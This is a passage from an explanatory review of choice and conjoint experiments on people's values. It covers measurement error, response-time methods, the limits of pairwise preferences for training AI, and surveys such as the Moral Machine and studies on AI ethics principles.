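Researchers can measure some of the noise by repeating a question. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) reran eight published conjoint studies with 3,289 respondents. After five tasks, respondents saw the first one again with the left and right profiles swapped. On average, they chose the same profile 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The figure ranged from 73% to 81% across studies. None of the 9,472 respondents across all the project's surveys reported noticing the repetition.

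People answered direct questions more consistently than they made conjoint choices. In a separate survey that people took twice, about a week apart, they repeated 80% of their conjoint choices, compared with 87% to 97% of their answers to direct questions about party and policy.

Clayton and colleagues assume that each respondent has a true preference in every task and reports the opposite with probability τ. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

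share who repeat their choice = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

When 77% repeat their choice, the error rate τ is about 13%. These errors pull every average towards an even split, so the correction divides the AMCE by 1 − 2τ. This makes every AMCE about 36% larger, so an estimate of 6.25 points becomes 8.5. Each marginal mean's distance from 50% grows by the same proportion.

Differences between groups can change in more surprising ways, because some groups contradict themselves more than others. Younger, male and non-white respondents were often less consistent. If an attribute truly shifts the choices of two groups by 15 points each, but one group repeats 85% of its choices and the other 73%, their uncorrected AMCEs are 12.5 and 10.2. That difference comes entirely from error, so the scale problem affects AMCEs too.

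When Clayton and colleagues corrected thousands of subgroup comparisons from the eight studies, about 82% of the gaps grew, 12% shrank and 5% changed sign. In one study, men and women had seemed to differ by 4 points in how they judged immigrants who had previously entered the country without authorisation. After the correction, the gap was half a point and no longer distinguishable from zero.

The correction treats reversals as mistakes, whereas a logit treats them as evidence of a weak preference. If each person picks a private assistant 87% of the time, 77% will make the same choice when asked again, and the correction will turn the 87% into 100%. That correctly describes how many people prefer privacy but overstates how often they will choose it.

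Some evidence supports treating reversals as mistakes. Under a logit model, people should contradict themselves more often when two options are close in value. But Clayton and colleagues found that consistency hardly depended on which profiles people saw or how much the profiles differed, except in extreme and unrealistic designs. This evidence isn't decisive, because two profiles that look very different may still be about equally attractive to a particular respondent.

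The rate of reversals also varies with the design. After a forced-choice experiment, Robinson and colleagues showed people a pair of candidates again, and 13% contradicted their earlier choice. When they added a third candidate to another earlier pair, 19% reversed the order of the original two.

### Ratings, ties and budgets of votes

Researchers can also ask people directly how much they care. Robinson and colleagues had respondents rate each candidate from 0 to 100. Within each person's answers, the correlation between ratings and forced choices was only 0.47. For people who ranked six candidates at a time, the correlation between ratings and ranks was 0.65, so rankings capture gradations that a single choice misses. The AMCEs from choices and from ratings were nearly the same, with correlations of 0.92 or more. Ratings therefore add information about individuals but would change few conclusions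 about the average. They are also hard to compare between people, because two people who care equally may give different ratings.

Another approach is to let people declare a tie. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) suggest telling annotators to do so unless one AI response is significantly better than the other. Each remaining preference then indicates a substantial difference. But small improvements disappear from the data, so they recommend this only for the narrow set of tasks where a coarse standard such as pass or fail is enough.

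Giving respondents a fixed number of credits to spend on votes for or against several proposals forces them to set priorities. Casting n votes on one proposal takes n² credits, so someone with 100 credits can cast ten votes on one proposal or five on each of four. Because each extra vote on a proposal takes more credits than the last, people have a reason to spread their votes roughly in proportion to how much they care about each one.

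In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) randomly assigned Americans to a vote budget, to ordinary agree–disagree questions, or to the same questions followed by one about personal importance. Both the vote budget and the importance question were better than the ordinary questions at identifying people who cared enough about an issue to act on it. This is good evidence that the answers reflect real differences in how much people care. The importance question is much simpler to ask, however, and the vote budget still measures only how much someone cares about a proposal relative to the others, because everyone gets the same number of credits no matter how much they care overall.

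### How long people take to decide

People tend to decide faster when one option is much better. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to estimate a population's average preference, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice.

They rely on the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard model of quick decisions in psychology. It describes a person's leaning as a point that starts at zero and moves randomly, with a steady drift v towards the better option. The drift equals the utility difference. The person decides when the point reaches +b or −b, so b measures caution. The probability of choosing the better option is

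P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

which is the logit again. Choices alone reveal only the product of b and v. The average decision time depends on them differently. When the person decides, the point is on average at b × tanh(bv), and it got there at an average speed of v, so the average time is b × tanh(bv) / v. Consider one person with v = 1 and b = 0.5, and another with v = 2 and b = 0.25. Both pick the better option 73% of the time, but the second takes a quarter as long.

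Echenique and colleagues assume that v varies between people while b is the same for everyone. They count each choice as +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time, and average the results. If b is 1, a choice made after 0.25 units of time gets a weight of 3, one made after 0.5 units gets 1, and one made after 2 units gets a weight close to 0. They prove that a person's weighted choice equals their drift on average, whatever that drift is, so the average over everyone is the population's average utility difference. In the candour example this is −0.2, whereas a logit fitted to the pooled choices gives −0.05 however many people answer.

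The shared b is also unknown, but researchers can estimate it from how often people respond very fast, because such responses become rarer as people need more evidence before deciding. Echenique and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate approaches the true average as the sample grows.

In simulations, its error kept shrinking with more data, while the error of the ordinary logit levelled off. They then used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. Estimating each person's weights from all of that person's choices and averaging them gave a target, which the method had to recover from anonymous choices. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity between estimate and target was about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for the logit. (A value of 1 means that the weights have exactly the same proportions.)

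The improvement on real data is small because the logit was already close to the target. The test also compared only the relative sizes of the weights, and the target came from choices alone, so the results don't show that response times measure strength of preference across people.

That comparison assumes that everyone has the same noise and is equally cautious. If one person has twice the drift, twice the noise and twice the caution of another, both will make the same choices in the same time, so response times can't distinguish between them without the assumption of equal noise. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for varying caution and for time spent reading. Both would matter for AI training data, where annotators may read several paragraphs before they choose. Standard datasets of this kind don't yet record response times.

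### The limits of comparisons for training AI

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only answers to "which do you prefer?" can always find the model that people like best, however good those answers are. Their proof uses two prompts and two models, each of which gives the better response to a different prompt. Two developers may agree about which response to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would provide identical data but want different models, so any such method must fail at least one of them.

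Zhao and colleagues show how large the loss can be. They treat an AI model as having a set of learned methods for answering questions, and training as the process that determines when it uses each one. The numbers below illustrate a simple example of theirs, in which the model can't tell three questions apart and has to use the same method for all of them.

| Usefulness of the answer | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
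|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick method | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Specialised method | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful method | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The careful method is the most useful overall, but it doesn't give the best answer to any question, and the quick method beats it on two out of three questions. If each 0.9 were 0.1, no comparison would change, but the careful method would be the least useful. A developer can't tell from comparisons alone which situation is real.

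The main theorem covers every pretrained model and every training method that uses only comparisons. For each combination, some pattern of usefulness makes the best achievable model better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of methods. This is true even with unlimited, error-free comparisons from a single consistent judge. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that developers usually lose this much.

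Noise in people's choices could in principle reveal how strong their preferences are, since a logit model converts choice percentages into utility differences. But the developer would have to know exactly how the noise depends on utility. Zhao and colleagues prove that the loss returns under another plausible form of noise, in which the chance of choosing a response is proportional to its utility. A few direct measurements of usefulness help much more. To keep the loss within a constant factor, the number of measurements needs to grow only with the square of the logarithm of the number of methods.

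Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs of responses. This took the annotators roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing the better response. In one experiment, annotators also compared two models that differed on only three prompts and said which they preferred overall. Training on the stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices.

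In a larger test with a chatbot, the two kinds of training produced the preferred response about equally often (52% and 51%). When cases were weighted by the stated payment, the figures were 57% and 53%. Training on payments did better on differences in substance and worse on differences in style, as one would expect if it concentrates on the errors that matter most.

The payments were hypothetical, and Whitfill and Slocum assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to an annotator. They also divide each annotator's payments by the standard deviation of those payments, to put everyone on a similar scale. This scaling is reasonable for their purpose, because they treat annotators as sources of information about the developer's single preference. In a survey of the public, the same scaling would give someone who barely cares about any of the responses as much influence as someone who cares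 a great deal.

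## What have choice experiments found about the values people want in AI?

The largest choice experiment about AI is the Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad and colleagues opened in 2016 and reported on in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors saw a self-driving car that could not avoid an accident and chose whom it should spare. People in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions.

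The possible victims differed in six main attributes: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The scenarios also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The AMCEs were 50 to 60 points for sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, and about 50 for sparing the young over the old. They were 30 to 40 points each for legal crossing and high status, nearly 20 for fitness, and about 10 each for being female and being a pedestrian.

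These figures can't be compared directly with AMCEs from ordinary conjoint experiments. For each main attribute, the site set two otherwise similar groups against each other, such as young people and old people. The AMCE is then the share of decisions that spared the young minus the share that spared the old, so 50 points means a split of 75% to 25%. Such an effect can reach 100 points, whereas a two-level attribute in an ordinary experiment can't exceed 50. Its sign also matches the majority's preference more reliably, because the groups differ in few other ways that could affect the decision. But the decisions reveal little about trade-offs between attributes, such as how many old people visitors would sacrifice for one child.

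Awad and colleagues also grouped 130 countries by how similar their AMCEs were, which produced a Western cluster, an Eastern one that includes Japan and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern one that includes much of Latin America. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, which also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The clusters are based on national averages, so they don't show how much people within a country disagree. The forty million decisions make the averages precise, but the sample isn't representative because visitors chose to come to the site and many were young, educated men.

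### Scoring language models against the human average

Researchers have since used these averages as a yardstick for language models. For example, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, put between 5,000 and 50,000 similar dilemmas to each of 52 models from 2023 and 2024. They calculated nine AMCEs for each model and measured its distance from people as

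distance = √ Σ (model's AMCE − human AMCE)²

Proprietary models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters were relatively close to people. Among the open models, larger ones tended to be closer. Updates did not reliably bring a model closer.

A small distance is hard to interpret because the formula doesn't distinguish between exaggerating a human preference and reversing it. GPT-4 models had an AMCE above 0.9 for sparing humans over pets, compared with about 0.6 for people. For fitness, they had −0.1, compared with 0.2 for people. Both gaps are about 0.3, so they add about the same amount to the distance, although the models exaggerated the human preference in the first case and reversed it in the second. An update to Gemini 1.5 Flash reversed its preference between pedestrians and passengers, changing its AMCE for sparing pedestrians from −0.7 to +0.7, but the gap from the human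 figure of about 0.1 only shrank from 0.8 to 0.6.

The human averages are also moderate partly because people disagree. A model that always sided with the majority would have an AMCE of 1 on each of the six main attributes and a distance of about 1.6 from people, while a model that answered at random would have a distance of about 1. To reach zero, a model would have to spare the old in a quarter of the dilemmas about age, as if each answer came from a different visitor to the website. That may be a reasonable goal for simulating a population, but it is an odd one for a car. It would be more informative to report how often a model agrees with the majority and, separately, how extreme its answers are.

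### Eleven principles, four at a time

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, 829 people in four countries each made 11 choices between two AI systems. Each system came with four ethical principles, drawn at random from 11 that recur in published guidelines. Each principle had a short description, so responsibility, for example, meant that developers accept legal liability for malfunctions and support whistle-blowers. Respondents imagined the system diagnosing an illness, assessing their bank loan application or teaching them.

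The researchers fitted a logit with one set of weights and then a latent class model with four classes. The table gives the weights of the six most popular principles, relative to solidarity, which has a weight of zero. The class names are the researchers' own.

| | Everyone | Privacy-centric (13%) | Balanced moderates (32%) | Ethically disengaged (47%) | Safety-conscious (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
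| Privacy | 0.23 | 1.57 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Justice and fairness | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Transparency | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Trust | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Avoiding harm | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 2.08 |
| Responsibility | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

Privacy, fairness and transparency rank highest on average, but no class of respondents ranks them that way. Privacy's high average depends heavily on the 13% who put it far ahead of everything else. The average for avoiding harm depends even more on the 8% who care about it most.

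The principles explain very little of what people chose. The logit model's reported log-likelihood implies that it assigned a geometric mean probability of 51% to the choices people made, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For the model with four classes, the figure is 53%.

The ranking of values depended on the setting. Fairness came first for bank loans, and avoiding harm mattered much more in medicine than elsewhere. Weights also varied by country, with privacy weighted at 0.37 among Australians and 0.08 among Chinese respondents. Noisier answers could explain why most of the Chinese weights were smaller than average, but privacy also fell from first place to fifth, behind fairness and transparency, so preferences probably differ too. The Chinese respondents also came from a different survey panel, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the country from that of the panel.

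The researchers rejected a mixed logit because it fitted worse than the simple logit, with a log-likelihood of −6,227 against −6,151. But a simple logit is a mixed logit whose weights don't vary, so the best-fitting mixed logit can't fit worse than the simple one. The software probably failed to find the best solution, or the two models differed in some other way. The result is therefore not evidence against continuous variation in tastes, and the four classes haven't been checked against a working mixed logit.

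### Who are the 47%?

The researchers suggest that people in the largest class leave ethics to institutions, since responsibility is the only principle with a statistically significant weight in that class. But a weight of 0.10 is weak evidence for this interpretation, and the description of responsibility was about developers' liability and didn't mention regulators.

Because every system listed exactly four principles, the weights show only which principles people prefer to others. Someone who considered all 11 principles essential would find any two lists equally good and would have weights of zero, just like someone who cared about none of them. The choices can therefore show that people treat the principles as interchangeable, but not that those people are "disengaged".

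Some members of the class may not have been paying attention. The only attention check came at the start of the survey, and no task appeared twice, so a respondent who clicked at random for 11 tasks would have gone unnoticed and been assigned to this class. By the study's estimates, about 64% of respondents in China belonged to the class, compared with about 35% in Australia. Differences in survey panels, culture or translation could each produce such a gap.

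Others may have been confused, because each task showed up to eight abstract principles and it isn't obvious how a system with "trust" differs from one with "responsibility". People who rated their own knowledge of AI as low were no more likely to be in the class. This is only slight evidence against confusion, since someone can know about AI and still not understand these descriptions.

The class may also contain people with strong but unusual priorities. If the two lists in a task are drawn independently, a given principle appears on only one of them in about five of a person's 11 tasks. Even if some respondents always chose the list that included dignity, there would have had to be at least 16 of them for the Bayesian information criterion to justify a separate class, and more if they did so less consistently. Smaller groups would be placed in whichever class fitted them best, where their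 opposing priorities would largely cancel out.

The published results can't settle which explanation is right, and the class is probably a mixture. A better design would vary the number of principles on each list, because people who value all of them would choose the longer list, while people who are indifferent or not reading would not. Response times could then help distinguish the people who are indifferent from those who aren't reading.

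### Giving an AI system the public's disagreements

Latent classes can also inform an AI system's decisions, as Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus proposed in *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021). They treat each class as a moral view and its share of the population as the system's degree of belief in that view. The system then chooses the option with the highest expected value across the views. They illustrated this with transport policy choices that traded taxes and travel time against injuries and deaths. A system that used the classes sometimes picked a different policy from one that used a single set of weights.

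Applying this rule to the four classes above, with their fitted weights as values, shows how much depends on scale. The expected weight of avoiding harm is

0.13 × 0.13 + 0.32 × 0.18 + 0.47 × 0.02 + 0.08 × 2.08 = 0.25

which moves it from fifth place to third. Two-thirds of the total comes from the 8% in the safety-conscious class, and only 4% comes from the largest class. If the members of that class are content with any list, nobody is harmed. If they were confused, or had different priorities that the model lumped together, the system would be ignoring nearly half the public.

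The rule also assumes that a weight of 2 in one class means twice as much as a weight of 1 in another, which people's choices can't establish. The proposal improves on a single average because it keeps a record of who disagrees. But somebody has to decide how to compare the classes, since the fitted model doesn't provide a way to do it.

### Ten dilemmas, asked twice

Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, gave Americans concrete dilemmas instead of lists of principles, asking how an AI assistant should respond when two values conflict. The five values were safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity, and each of the ten pairs had one scenario. Respondents saw all ten scenarios twice, the second time in a different order and with the two answers sometimes swapped. The analysis covers 1,649 people and counts a choice only if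 the person made it both times.

| Values in conflict | Scenario | Majority choice | Models choosing the same | People who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, equity | Student paper on racial achievement gaps | Honesty, 57% | 15% | 27% |
| Safety, autonomy | Design of a powerful drone | Autonomy, 55% | 14% | 22% |
| Safety, helpfulness | Stopping antidepressants without a doctor | Safety, 57% | 92% | 20% |
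| Safety, honesty | Ambiguous evidence about a drug | Honesty, 53% | 48% | 19% |
| Autonomy, equity | Satire that uses stereotypes about men | Autonomy, 74% | 30% | 18% |
| Helpfulness, equity | Choice of a building contractor | Helpfulness, 52% | 65% | 18% |
| Safety, equity | Loan approvals in poor neighbourhoods | Safety, 58% | 39% | 18% |
| Honesty, autonomy | Abandoning chemotherapy | Honesty, 62% | 99% | 16% |
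| Helpfulness, honesty | Feedback on a weak novel | Honesty, 72% | 87% | 15% |
| Helpfulness, autonomy | Resigning after a bad day | Helpfulness, 64% | 98% | 12% |

On average, people repeated 79% of their choices, about as often as in the conjoint studies that Clayton and colleagues reran. Those who changed their answers seem to have been undecided rather than careless. The same person took an average of nine seconds longer on pairs they answered inconsistently, and scenarios with more reversals also had longer response times. Longer or harder texts could explain some of the extra time. If reversals reflect indecision, leaving them out makes the public look more decided than it is.

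Mitic and colleagues gave a value one point each time a person consistently chose in its favour, then calculated each value's share of that person's points. The average shares were nearly equal, at about 20% for each value except equity, which had 16%. First priorities were less even: 33% of people put safety first, 23% honesty, 19% autonomy, 18% helpfulness and 8% equity.

The first priorities are fragile, which weakens the apparent evidence that the balanced average hides distinct factions. A person has at most ten points, so a one-point lead is at least 0.10 of the profile. Among people classified as putting safety first, the average lead was only 0.079, so at least a fifth of them must have had safety tied with another value.

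Mitic and colleagues don't explain how they broke ties. If ties went to whichever value comes first in the paper's usual order (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy, equity), people who answered all ten pairs consistently but at random would split 30/23/19/15/12 percent by top value, which is not far from the actual 33/18/23/19/8. This rule would also make the top value's average lead grow along the list, as the reported leads do, from about 0.08 for safety and helpfulness to 0.20 for equity. Mitic and colleagues read the last figure as a sign that the few people who put equity first care strongly about it. The figure may only reflect a tie-breaking rule under which equity, listed last, could never win a tie.

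Most people chose autonomy over safety in the drone scenario, safety over helpfulness in the antidepressant scenario, and helpfulness over autonomy in the resignation scenario, so no ranking of the three values fits all three majorities. The majorities of 72% and 74% show that the choices were not random. But each pair of values appeared in only one scenario, so it is unclear whether people were responding to the values or to the stories.

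One reason may be that the same label covers different behaviour. The "helpful" assistant does as asked when a user wants a schedule for stopping antidepressants, but urges caution when a user wants to resign, making them think about their savings first. Most individuals didn't follow a fixed ranking either. Among people who answered every pair consistently, only 23% made choices that fitted one, compared with 12% expected by chance.

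The scenario also matters more than the stakes. People chose autonomy 54% of the time in the two low-stakes scenarios and 46% in the two high-stakes ones. The two low-stakes scenarios differed much more from each other, with people choosing autonomy 74% of the time for satire and 36% for the resignation letter.

Mitic and colleagues put the same dilemmas to 23 language models, all older than today's best, and found that none gave autonomy or helpfulness the most weight. They conclude that 37% of people have a first priority that no model shares. Because of the ties, comparing answers scenario by scenario is safer than comparing first priorities. In five of the ten scenarios, most model answers went against the human majority, though Mitic and colleagues count only three. In four others, 87% to 99% of model answers sided with the human majority, compared with 57% to 72% of people's answers.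 GPT-4 similarly exaggerated human preferences in the Moral Machine dilemmas.

### Concrete features of AI products

Experiments on specific products avoid some of this ambiguity. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, 1,919 American job seekers chose between hiring systems that differed in six attributes. Compared with letting the AI decide alone, having a human decide after suggestions from the AI raised a system's chance of being chosen by 28.7 percentage points, and having a human decide among applicants the AI had screened raised it by 25.7. A right to human review after a rejection added 15.6 points, the option of a human evaluation from the start 12.9, an explanation 12.8 and an independent audit for bias 6.8. Cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30% to 10% added 28.5 points, about as much as having a human decide.

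If people wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, appeals should matter more when mistakes are common. The researchers decided in advance that a change of less than 5 points would be negligible. The effects of appeals, audits and the human option each changed by less than that as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the error-correction theory. It doesn't prove that people value appeals for their own sake, because respondents may have doubted that appeals would work in a system that made many mistakes.

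Even the largest of these effects need not reflect what most applicants want. By Ganter's formula, an attribute with three equally common levels can have an effect of up to about 67 points. An AMCE of 28.7 could arise if 43% of applicants put human decisions before everything else and the rest didn't care who decided. That is unlikely, but the average alone doesn't rule it out. Respondents also had to pick one of the two systems, so the results don't show how many would accept either. Nor do they show how long applicants would wait for an appeal, because appeals and explanations were presented without drawbacks.

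Zou estimated how much users would pay each month for features of AI assistants: $11.20 to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training data. The value of avoiding human review was $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks and $9.45 for tasks that were not sensitive, while the value of avoiding sponsored answers hardly changed. Human review and use in training both fall under a principle such as "privacy", but users valued avoiding the first nearly four times as much as avoiding the second. Because the estimates come from a logit model with one set of weights for all users, they don't show whether most users would pay about $11 to avoid human review or a minority would pay far more.

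### Experiments on AI in health care

Health researchers have run more choice experiments on AI than anyone else. In *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues reviewed 27 studies with 28 experiments published up to March 2026. The samples ranged from 39 people to more than 2,000. Effectiveness, which covers attributes such as diagnostic accuracy, mattered most in 17 of the 30 applications. The format in which a tool presents information was one of the most common attributes but mattered least in nine applications.

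The range of levels may explain part of this ranking. Zhang and colleagues point to an experiment in which accuracy ranged from 60% to 100%, but diagnosis time ranged only from 0 to 30 minutes.

Twenty of the 28 experiments examined differences between people. Fifteen used a mixed logit, ten used latent classes and five used hierarchical Bayes, with some overlap. Only one examined scale, so apparent differences between groups of patients may just be noise. The average study reported 84% of the items on a standard checklist, but only 14 of the 27 studies described how they randomised the survey and only 15 reported how well their model performed. Some researchers may have taken these steps without reporting them.

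### First on one list, last on another

Privacy ranked first among the 11 ethical principles but was the least important attribute in eight of the health applications, four of them from a single study. These results are compatible because the health experiments usually included effectiveness as an attribute, while the study of principles did not.

| | Was performance on the list? | What mattered most |
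|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles | Only as part of "trust" | Privacy |
| Hiring systems | Yes, as the error rate | A human decision and fewer errors, about equally |
| AI assistants | No | No human review |
| Health care | Usually | Effectiveness, in 17 of 30 applications |

A finding that "people put privacy first" therefore has to be interpreted alongside the other values on the list. People's priorities also depend on the system's purpose. They gave more weight to avoiding harm in medicine, to fairness in lending, and to privacy in sensitive conversations. A single ranking of values for all AI systems would miss these differences.

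Several studies also found that people want a human to make or check important decisions. Job seekers strongly preferred this, and in an Australian experiment on radiation therapy reviewed by Zhang and colleagues, people would pay about $79 for an AI system that assisted clinicians instead of acting autonomously. But the users in Zou's study would pay to avoid human involvement. They were thinking of strangers reading their conversations, whereas the job seekers and patients were thinking of someone who could overrule a machine. A survey with "human oversight" as a single attribute would average these two reactions together.

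## Do choices in these experiments reflect people's values?

The job seekers who preferred a human decision were choosing between hypothetical hiring systems, and nobody got or lost a job as a result. Critics of such experiments object that people may not think hard about a choice without consequences, may give the answer that makes them look good, or may be wrong about what they would do.

### Real votes on real immigrants

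To test this objection, researchers need a real decision for which they know exactly what information people had. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) uses one from Switzerland. Until 2003, some municipalities used secret ballots to decide individual foreign residents' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet with each applicant's age, sex, education, origin, language skills and degree of integration. In 2014, the researchers showed similar profiles to 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities, with each person seeing one of five survey formats. They also tried one format on students and staff at a university in Zurich.

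In the real votes, people were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. The table compares the surveys with the votes on 21 such effects.

| Survey format | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two profiles in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 |
| Two profiles in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 |
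| Two profiles in prose, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 |
| One profile in a table | 5 | 19 |
| One profile in prose | 4 | 17 |
| Forced choice, students and staff | 7 | 28 |

The low average errors overstate how accurate the surveys were, because most of the true effects were close to zero. The format with one profile in prose was off by only 4 points on average, yet it found no clear effect of origin. A better test is whether a survey detects the large penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants. Both formats with two profiles in a table detected it among the general public, even though people had good reason to hide their prejudices.

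The single prose profile was the format most like the leaflet, but resembling the real decision didn't make it accurate. Hainmueller and colleagues think comparing two profiles made people pay more attention. When respondents judged one prose profile at a time, 72% accepted every applicant, compared with 56% when they judged two side by side in a table.

Even the best format underestimated how many applicants would be rejected, implying 21% when the real rate was 37%. A survey about AI may therefore be a better guide to which features matter than to how many people would accept a system.

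Accurate predictions of behaviour can still be a poor guide to values. The secret ballots recorded discrimination by origin, which the Swiss constitution prohibits and some of the voters might not have defended in public. Wages in dangerous jobs, from which economists infer the value of a longer life, are also flawed evidence. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) points out that the workers in these jobs have unusual preferences and must judge small risks, which most people judge badly.

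Evidence from moral dilemmas with real consequences is scarce. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) cite a 2021 study by Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, in which people preferred to leave the outcome to chance whether their decisions were hypothetical or had real incentives.

The wording of the question may matter as much as the stakes. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes earlier research in which three members of the Moral Machine team asked nearly 2,000 people about self-driving cars. People thought that a car should value passengers and pedestrians equally, but they would rather buy one that put its passengers first. Neither answer had consequences, but the first was about what is right for everybody and the second was about what people want for themselves. A survey on values for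 AI needs to make clear which of these respondents should answer about.

### The option that was missing

The Moral Machine made visitors decide who should die, so they couldn't answer that a car should ignore age, gender or status. Bigman and Gray (2020) added that option in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asking 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how engineers should program self-driving cars, with a separate question for each attribute. About half had to say which group the car should save, while the others could also choose to treat both groups equally. On the gender question, 87.7% of those who had to pick a group saved women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

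Bigman and Gray assigned people to the two conditions at random, so about 98% of those who had to choose would presumably also have preferred equal treatment. At least 87% of these people must have picked women. When a survey makes them choose, people who think gender should make no difference evidently follow a second preference rather than choosing at random, and the forced choice records only that second preference.

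In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues argued that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it in their own choices, which would have produced an average effect near zero. The figures for gender suggest that people don't behave this way. Awad and colleagues' objection to the wording is stronger. The options favouring one group mentioned killing the other, while the equal-treatment option didn't mention killing, although somebody would still die.

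Bigman and Gray had tested this in a second study, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the attribute. Most people still chose this option for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. Awad and colleagues calculate that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions. So the wording accounts for part of the result, but large majorities still favoured ignoring gender, fitness and status.

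Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 visitors who, after 13 dilemmas, had set a slider for each attribute. The middle of the slider meant equal treatment, and it was the most common position for gender and fitness. On the sliders, visitors still favoured humans over pets, larger groups, younger people and pedestrians who crossed legally. The slider answers clearly contradicted the dilemma choices only on status, where visitors had favoured high-status people in the dilemmas but mostly treated everyone the same on the slider.

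The two teams still disagree about age, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to treat the young and the old equally. The slider results don't resolve the disagreement, because each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices.

Bigman and Gray argue that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white victims, the average of their choices might have revealed a racial bias, but that would not mean people want racist cars.

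A car can treat people equally under more than one rule. Paulo and colleagues distinguish impartiality, which means that personal characteristics play no part in the decision, from the rule that then decides the case. Suppose a woman is in the car's path, and the car can avoid her only by swerving into a man. Staying on course is impartial, but the woman dies every time, whereas a random choice gives both an equal chance of surviving. In their study, people found staying on course more attractive than choosing at random. So the 97.9% of people who wanted equality were probably not asking for a lottery.

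### The same patients, ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and their time on the waiting list. Participants saw the same six pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, with the patients and features in a different order.

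The larger of the two studies had 52 people in the analysis. Respondents departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time in three controversial pairs, and 1% of the time or less in three easy pairs. Only five people never changed an answer.

Allowing for differences between people, these rates imply that two answers to the same controversial question would agree about 80% of the time. Clayton and colleagues found a similar rate (77%) when they repeated questions within a single survey, as did Mitic and colleagues (79%). A gap of several days may therefore add little to the inconsistency already present after a few minutes.

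Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. In one of the controversial pairs, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They also changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that the two patients had similar claims, as a logit model predicts.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions, and found that people changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time. They also fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers in each session. The models for the same person agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew. Some people relied on fewer features in later sessions, either because they were getting tired or because they had worked out what they thought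 was important. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow changes that came from working out what matters, but the choices look the same in both cases.

Keswani and colleagues have weaker evidence that people's moral views changed than that their answers did. Sixty answers give only an imprecise model of how someone weighs eight features, so inconsistent answers would make a person's models differ from session to session even if their views stayed the same. The researchers also found that a neural network's error rate was 16 points higher for the least stable people than for the most stable. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict an answer that the person would not repeat.

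### Values that people won't trade

Some people keep changing their minds about two patients, while others refuse to compare options at all. Psychologists call a value *protected* if a person will not give up any of it for something else, such as money. In a *taboo trade-off*, even considering the exchange seems wrong, as when somebody offers to buy a child. Paulo and colleagues cite De Freitas and Cikara, who found that people were outraged by cars programmed to kill members of a particular social group, even when it wasn't a group they favoured.

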